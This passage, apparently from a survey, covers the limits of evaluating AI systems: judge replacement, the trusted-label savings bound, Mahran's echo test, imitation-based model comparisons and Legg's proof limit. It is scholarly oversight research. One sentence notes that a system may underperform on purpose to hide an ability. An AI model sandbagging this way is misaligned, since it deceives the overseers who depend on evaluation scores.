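Developers withdraw old models and release new ones, so an organisation that relies on a model judge will eventually have to replace it. Yang, Hou and Yang compared judges of different sizes and generations on four sets of answers. Only one upgrade, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, reliably improved accuracy, and only on two sets. On one set, the largest Qwen3 judge was right 68 per cent of the time and the smallest 46 per cent, but on another the largest scored 77 per cent and the smallest 78. No judge was best on every set. The newest MiniMax judge still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing.

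The choice of judge can also change which systems rank highest. Han and Kim had five recent models rejudge 4,000 LMArena comparisons between nine systems. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked only two in the opposite order to the human votes, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 reversed six. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, and a random ranking would reverse 18 on average. Someone without human votes to compare could therefore get very different rankings depending on the model they used. The results don't show that Haiku is a more accurate judge than Opus, because the human votes record what users liked.

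*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends that organisations test a new judge on a fixed set of old answers before using it. If all the scores have moved by the same amount, the organisation can adjust for the shift. If the ranking of some answers has changed, the new judge should mark everything again. If the new judge can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, the organisation should not publish its scores. Iacob and colleagues delete old scores for much the same reason.

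### How many trusted labels a judge can save

A common compromise is to let a model mark many answers and use a few trusted labels, usually from experts, to correct its bias. Suppose the model accepts 80 per cent of 100,000 answers. Experts check 200 of them and find that its acceptance rate is 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected score is 74 per cent. Because the correction comes from only 200 answers, it limits the precision of the result.

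Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels, the labels can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, however many verdicts the judge provides. They then considered a judge whose verdicts are right no more often than the examinee's answers, though at least half the time. In that case ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the factor cannot exceed 2. A measurement that needs 1,000 trusted labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

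Even an accurate judge can be of little help. Suppose the examinee answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge agrees with the experts on 900 of its verdicts. If the judge's 100 mistakes are all rejections of correct answers, it catches every wrong answer, and the factor is 1.8. If it instead accepts all 100 wrong answers, it has accepted everything and provides no information, so the factor is 1.

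Without any correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. One system gets the same 80 right and 15 more, and another gets the 80 right and 5 more. The first system answers 95 questions correctly but scores 85, because it disagrees with the key on the 15 extra questions it got right. The second answers 85 correctly but scores 95, because it disagrees with the key on only 5.

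The limit applies when an examinee surpasses its judge, or when a model judges its own work no more accurately than it produces it. It doesn't apply when checking is much easier than solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the examinee, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 4. Dorner and colleagues also mention that specialised judges with plenty of training data might avoid the limit. But in their tests on MMLU and on conversations, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged much weaker ones, and was often well below 2.

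### Between human marking and a closed loop

Few researchers propose to remove people from evaluation all at once. The survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues describes the change as a ladder with five levels:

- At L0, people judge each answer.
- At L1, people supply a standard that a program or model can apply to many answers.
- At L2, the rewards no longer depend on human evaluation.
- At L3, models also generate the tasks and environments they learn from.
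- At L4, the models, rewards and tasks all develop together in a closed loop.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is arguably still at L1, because each new evaluator has to do well on examples that people or tests have already marked. The survey treats L4 as an ideal and warns that models and evaluators might adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stagnates or declines. The levels describe who does the work during training, so a higher level doesn't mean more reliable marks. Even at L4, a developer could let a system train on its own marks while outsiders continue to audit it with benchmarks it has no part in.

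Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would keep people involved differently, by evaluating a person and an AI as a team. They worry mainly that benchmarks which set AI against people encourage developers to replace workers. They propose cheap tests of the AI alone, then tests with simulated users to see how well it cooperates, and finally tests with real people before release. The last stage would measure the quality of the work, what the person learned and whether they relied on the AI too much or too little. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is slow and expensive, and that simulated users show less fatigue and bias than real ones.

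Unlike a benchmark, a team's score doesn't measure the AI's ability alone. If a person solves 50 per cent of some problems alone, the AI solves 80 per cent and together they solve 75 per cent, the AI has helped the person, but the team's score understates what the AI can do. Somebody also has to mark the team's work, so the original difficulty remains when the AI surpasses every available marker.

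Teams of people and AI may be more useful as examiners. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which such teams appraised systematic reviews of research with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than people or AI did alone. As in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, the AI could point out specific errors for the person to confirm. It should not be a copy of the model being tested, or a closely related model, because it would probably overlook the same mistakes.

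## What an evaluator can certify about a sharper examinee

A judge that can't tell a valid proof from a flawed one has to give both the same mark, so its marks can't show whether an examinee knows the difference. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) builds a mathematical theory on this observation to work out what an evaluator can learn about an examinee that notices more than the evaluator does.

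### The echo test

In Mahran's theory, each agent sorts inputs into classes. It can't tell inputs in the same class apart, so it responds to all of them the same way. One agent is sharper than another if it separates every pair of inputs the other separates, and at least one more.

Suppose the only inputs are the numbers 1 to 4, and an evaluator can tell only whether a number is small (1 or 2) or large (3 or 4). The evaluator sends each number to an examinee and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that number. If it sends 2, it accepts either 1 or 2. Mahran calls this the echo test.

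An examinee that can tell all four numbers apart passes by returning each one exactly. An examinee that, like the evaluator, sees only small and large can pass by returning 1 for small numbers and 3 for large ones. In both cases the evaluator sees every small number get a small reply and every large number get a large one. The sharper examinee gets no credit for its extra ability, even though it did nothing to hide it.

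The argument works for any number of inputs. Each of a sharper examinee's classes lies entirely within one of the evaluator's classes, so the examinee has enough information to determine which class the evaluator puts an input in. It can then give a reply the evaluator will accept, if one exists.

An examinee that misses one of the evaluator's distinctions can't do this. Suppose it recognises 1 and 4 but can't tell 2 from 3. It has to give both the same reply, and whether that reply is "small" or "large", it is wrong for one of them. An evaluator that sends both numbers will see the mistake.

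This examinee fails even though it has three classes and the evaluator has only two. Neither is sharper, because only the examinee can tell 1 from 2 and only the evaluator can tell 2 from 3. Mahran expects this to be usual for agents built differently. An examinee that fails the echo test may therefore be far better than the evaluator at everything except telling apart the pair it confused.

### Why a pass sets a floor but no ceiling

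Passing the echo test on every input shows that the examinee separates at least everything the evaluator separates. The examinee may separate more, but the test can't show whether it does. Mahran proves that no test the evaluator can grade from what it sees can certify more about an examinee's distinctions than the echo test does. For example, an evaluator that sees only whether a number is small or large has to accept the same replies to 1 as to 2, so the examinee never needs to know more than that to pass.

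His more realistic example uses worked solutions to a problem. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A marker who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten classes. An examinee that follows the reasoning and one that ignores it can get identical marks, and a longer marking guide would not separate them if it still covered only the final answer. An examinee that misreads 8 as 3 fails, however well it follows the reasoning. No one can tell from the marks that the marker was inadequate.

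A low score alone also can't prove that a system lacks an ability, because the system may be underperforming on purpose.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) also concludes that evaluators tend to underestimate intelligence, as people have done with animals and with other human cultures. But it acknowledges that people may overestimate a machine's intelligence if it looks human.

An agent can't find its own ceiling by examining itself. If the evaluator in the example sees 1 and later 2, it gets the same impression twice, so it can't report the difference when describing its own abilities. A model can list the questions it knows it got wrong, but not the distinctions it has never noticed. It might notice one if it saw both inputs side by side, because the theory treats the pair as a new input. Otherwise it needs help from an agent that can already tell them apart. Certifying that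 this agent is sharp enough would require a still sharper one, and so on. Mahran sees no point at which this regress ends with an evaluator that someone has shown to be adequate.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a tool called a probe. If the probe's readings differ between two inputs, the model represents those inputs differently. Matching readings are inconclusive, because the model may not distinguish the inputs or the probe may not detect the difference.

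### How two weak evaluators can outdo each of their members

Suppose another evaluator sees only whether a number is odd or even. It separates {1,3} from {2,4}, so it can't tell 1 from 3. But if one evaluator reports that a number is small and the other that it is even, the number must be 2. Together they can identify all four numbers, which neither can do alone.

| What the examinee can tell apart | Can it satisfy the small/large evaluator? | Can it satisfy the odd/even evaluator? |
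|---|---|---|
| All four numbers | yes | yes |
| Only small from large | yes | no |
| Only odd from even | no | yes |
| Everything except 2 from 3 | no | no |

Only an examinee that separates all four numbers can satisfy both evaluators, so passing both tests establishes a higher minimum ability than passing either one. Neither a third evaluator that separated {1,4} from {2,3} nor a second copy of the small/large evaluator would add anything, because the first two already separate every pair. Mahran's general rule is that another evaluator adds something only if it separates a pair of inputs that the existing group can't.

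This is a reason to choose judges that differ from one another, as well as ones that are individually good. How the organisers combine the verdicts also matters. Suppose a panel has two small/large evaluators and one odd/even evaluator, and an examinee replies 1 when the panel sends 2. The small/large evaluators accept the reply and the odd/even evaluator rejects it. A majority vote would pass the examinee and discard the only information the odd/even evaluator added.

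Letting any judge veto an answer would keep that information, but judges also reject good answers by mistake. If five judges each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, a veto rule rejects 41 per cent of them. The organisers can reduce these mistaken vetoes by requiring a dissenting judge to point to a specific error that others can check, as in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking.

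### When a sharper examinee shows what it can see

Mahran accepts that an evaluator can recognise a sharper agent if that agent chooses to reveal itself. In a well-known example from cryptography, a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that he can't tell apart. He shows them to a friend, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who also saw no difference would be right half the time, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

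The colour-blind person can mark his friend's answers because he knows whether he swapped the balls. He learns that the balls differ and that his friend can see the difference, but he still can't check which ball is red. Similarly, Mahran notes that an agent can learn that its supervisor makes a distinction the agent doesn't, without being able to confirm that the supervisor's answers are right.

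*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker et al., 2026) uses a hidden assignment of this kind to compare language models. One model, the distinguisher, converses with either another copy of itself or a different model imitating it, and then guesses which. If it does no better than chance, the imitator ranks at least as high as the distinguisher. In *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) reasons that such an imitator can do everything the distinguisher (B) can, "at least from B's perspective". The result is again a lower bound on the imitator's ability, set by the evaluator.

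The researchers ran 2,160 of these conversations with nine models. The ranking broadly agreed with public leaderboards, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the top, even though nobody had written any questions or answers. For a few pairs, they also varied the length of the conversation. When Gemini was the possible imitator, Claude Opus guessed correctly 40 per cent of the time with one turn and 90 per cent with three or more. Ministral 8B, a small model, was a poor judge of Gemini's imitations however many turns it had. This fits Mahran's view that more questions don't make up for an evaluator's inability to see a difference.

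However, the differences that distinguishers notice may have little to do with intelligence. Most conversations included questions about identity or style, and only about 7 per cent included questions on subjects such as mathematics or science but none about identity or style. A stronger model could fail simply because it doesn't know how a weaker one talks. The results also don't rank models on a single scale of ability. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, with a success rate of 91 per cent, but it was right only 55 per cent of the time as a distinguisher. When the researchers counted one model as matching another only if distinguishers did no better than chance, A matched C in slightly less than 60 per cent of the cases where A matched B and B matched C.

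### What the partition theory assumes

The largest gap in Mahran's theory is that a system can distinguish inputs without being able to do anything with them. A system that only copies its input passes any evaluator's echo test. Because Mahran counts copying as a form of perception, a language model that can repeat any prompt exactly distinguishes every possible prompt. This includes distinguishing a true theorem from a false one, whether or not the model knows which is true. An examinee may also see every digit of a large number but be unable to factor it.

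Mahran proves that if two questions have no correct answer in common, an examinee that can't tell them apart must get at least one wrong, but does not prove the converse. Language models can usually copy their prompts, and so can tell them apart, which means this result seldom explains their mistakes. Those are mostly failures of competence. The theory is more informative about judges, provided we count only the distinctions that affect their verdicts. A language model acting as a judge may be able to quote both a valid proof and a flawed one word for word, but if it gives both full marks, its marks don't help anyone choose between them.

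The theory also assumes that an examinee always gives the same reply to the same input and remembers nothing from earlier questions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the examinee that confuses 2 with 3 could reply 2 half the time and 3 the other half, which would give it a one in four chance of passing on both numbers. Mahran proves that no other way of randomising does better. If the evaluator sends each number five times, the chance of passing every time is at most one in 1,024. The evaluator can therefore easily rule out chance passes by repeating questions, but systems with memory need a different theory.

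Exhaustive testing is a more serious assumption. Suppose an examinee confuses two of a million inputs and answers only one of them wrongly. An evaluator that tests 1,000 inputs chosen at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the mistake. Mahran doesn't calculate how many inputs an evaluator needs to test, and a pass certifies the floor only for the inputs tested. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through years of ordinary games until researchers trained a program to look for one.

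### Does the evaluator have to resemble the examinee?

Testing every input is impossible in practice, so an evaluator has to infer an examinee's general ability from a sample. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* measures general intelligence by how evenly a learner succeeds across the situations it can encounter. It argues that an evaluator that isn't cognitively close to the learner can't rank the learner's intelligence both accurately and efficiently. In a revised version, *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), the evaluator's accuracy declines gradually as evaluator and learner diverge, until reliable evaluation becomes impossible. Both versions warn that people may lose the ability to evaluate AI systems that develop independently.

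An evaluator that resembles its examinee can learn more from a short test, because it knows how the examinee's abilities go together and can infer some from others. But it doesn't need that resemblance to judge a result it can check, such as checkmate. The case for resemblance is therefore strongest for general intelligence, where the evaluator has to draw conclusions about tasks it hasn't set.

This recommendation partly conflicts with the case for diverse judges. An evaluator that closely resembles the examinee can predict more from a few answers but is also more likely to share its blind spots, as Goel and colleagues found with model judges. An organisation could use a similar evaluator to decide what to test and less similar ones to look for errors.

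### Intelligent enough for a particular evaluator

Murty and colleagues define success relative to the evaluator's limits. An evaluator questions either the model or a genuine source of acceptable answers, then accepts or rejects it. If the evaluator accepts the genuine source 95 per cent of the time and the model 93 per cent, the difference is 0.02. A learning system is pseudointelligent, relative to a given kind of evaluator, if for every ability in a given set, the models it produces almost always keep this difference below a chosen threshold.

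In Murty and colleagues' framework, both the model and the evaluator learn from examples of the ability being tested. They argue that developers who put more resources into a model should also put more into its evaluator, including examples and computing power. Otherwise the model may pass only because the evaluator has fallen behind. They haven't worked out how fast the evaluator's resources need to grow.

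They also reject self-evaluation as evidence of intelligence when the evaluator comes directly from the trained model. Both learned from the same examples, so the evaluator will accept the wrong answers that the model learned. They would train the evaluator on a separate set of examples. This should expose errors caused by gaps in one set, but the model and evaluator may still share errors that come from the training method.

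The framework is less suited to a model that surpasses its standard, because the definition of pseudointelligence counts any difference in acceptance rates, even one in the model's favour. If human experts set the standard and the evaluator accepts 80 per cent of their answers, a model with an acceptance rate of 99 per cent differs from them by 0.19 and may not count as pseudointelligent. Turing's imitation game had the same problem, since a machine could fail by giving answers that were too good to be human.

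### Legg's limit on proving that a predictor is strong

A mathematical proof that a system is powerful would avoid the need to test every input. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that such proofs are possible only for systems of limited power. His examinees are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

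No program can learn every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor, someone can write a second program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that learns all sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits.

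Legg used this to limit what anyone can prove. Suppose a fairly short set of axioms could prove that some predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. A program could search all possible proofs until it found this one, then print the predictor. The program would contain only the axioms, a search procedure and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. But a predictor that strong has a complexity of about a million bits, so no short program can print it, and the proof can't exist. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. By the same reasoning, it may be possible to certify stronger predictors using more complex axioms, but only up to roughly the complexity of the axioms.

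The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because the sequences that require complex predictors are almost impossible to generate. Legg shows that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. By the 400th digit, this limit exceeds 10^120 steps, far beyond any real computer. However, the program is much too slow to use, so the practical question is how quickly a predictor learns, which the theorem doesn't cover.

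Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But no finite experiment can settle whether a predictor has learned a sequence in his sense, because its record so far, good or bad, doesn't show whether it will make more mistakes.
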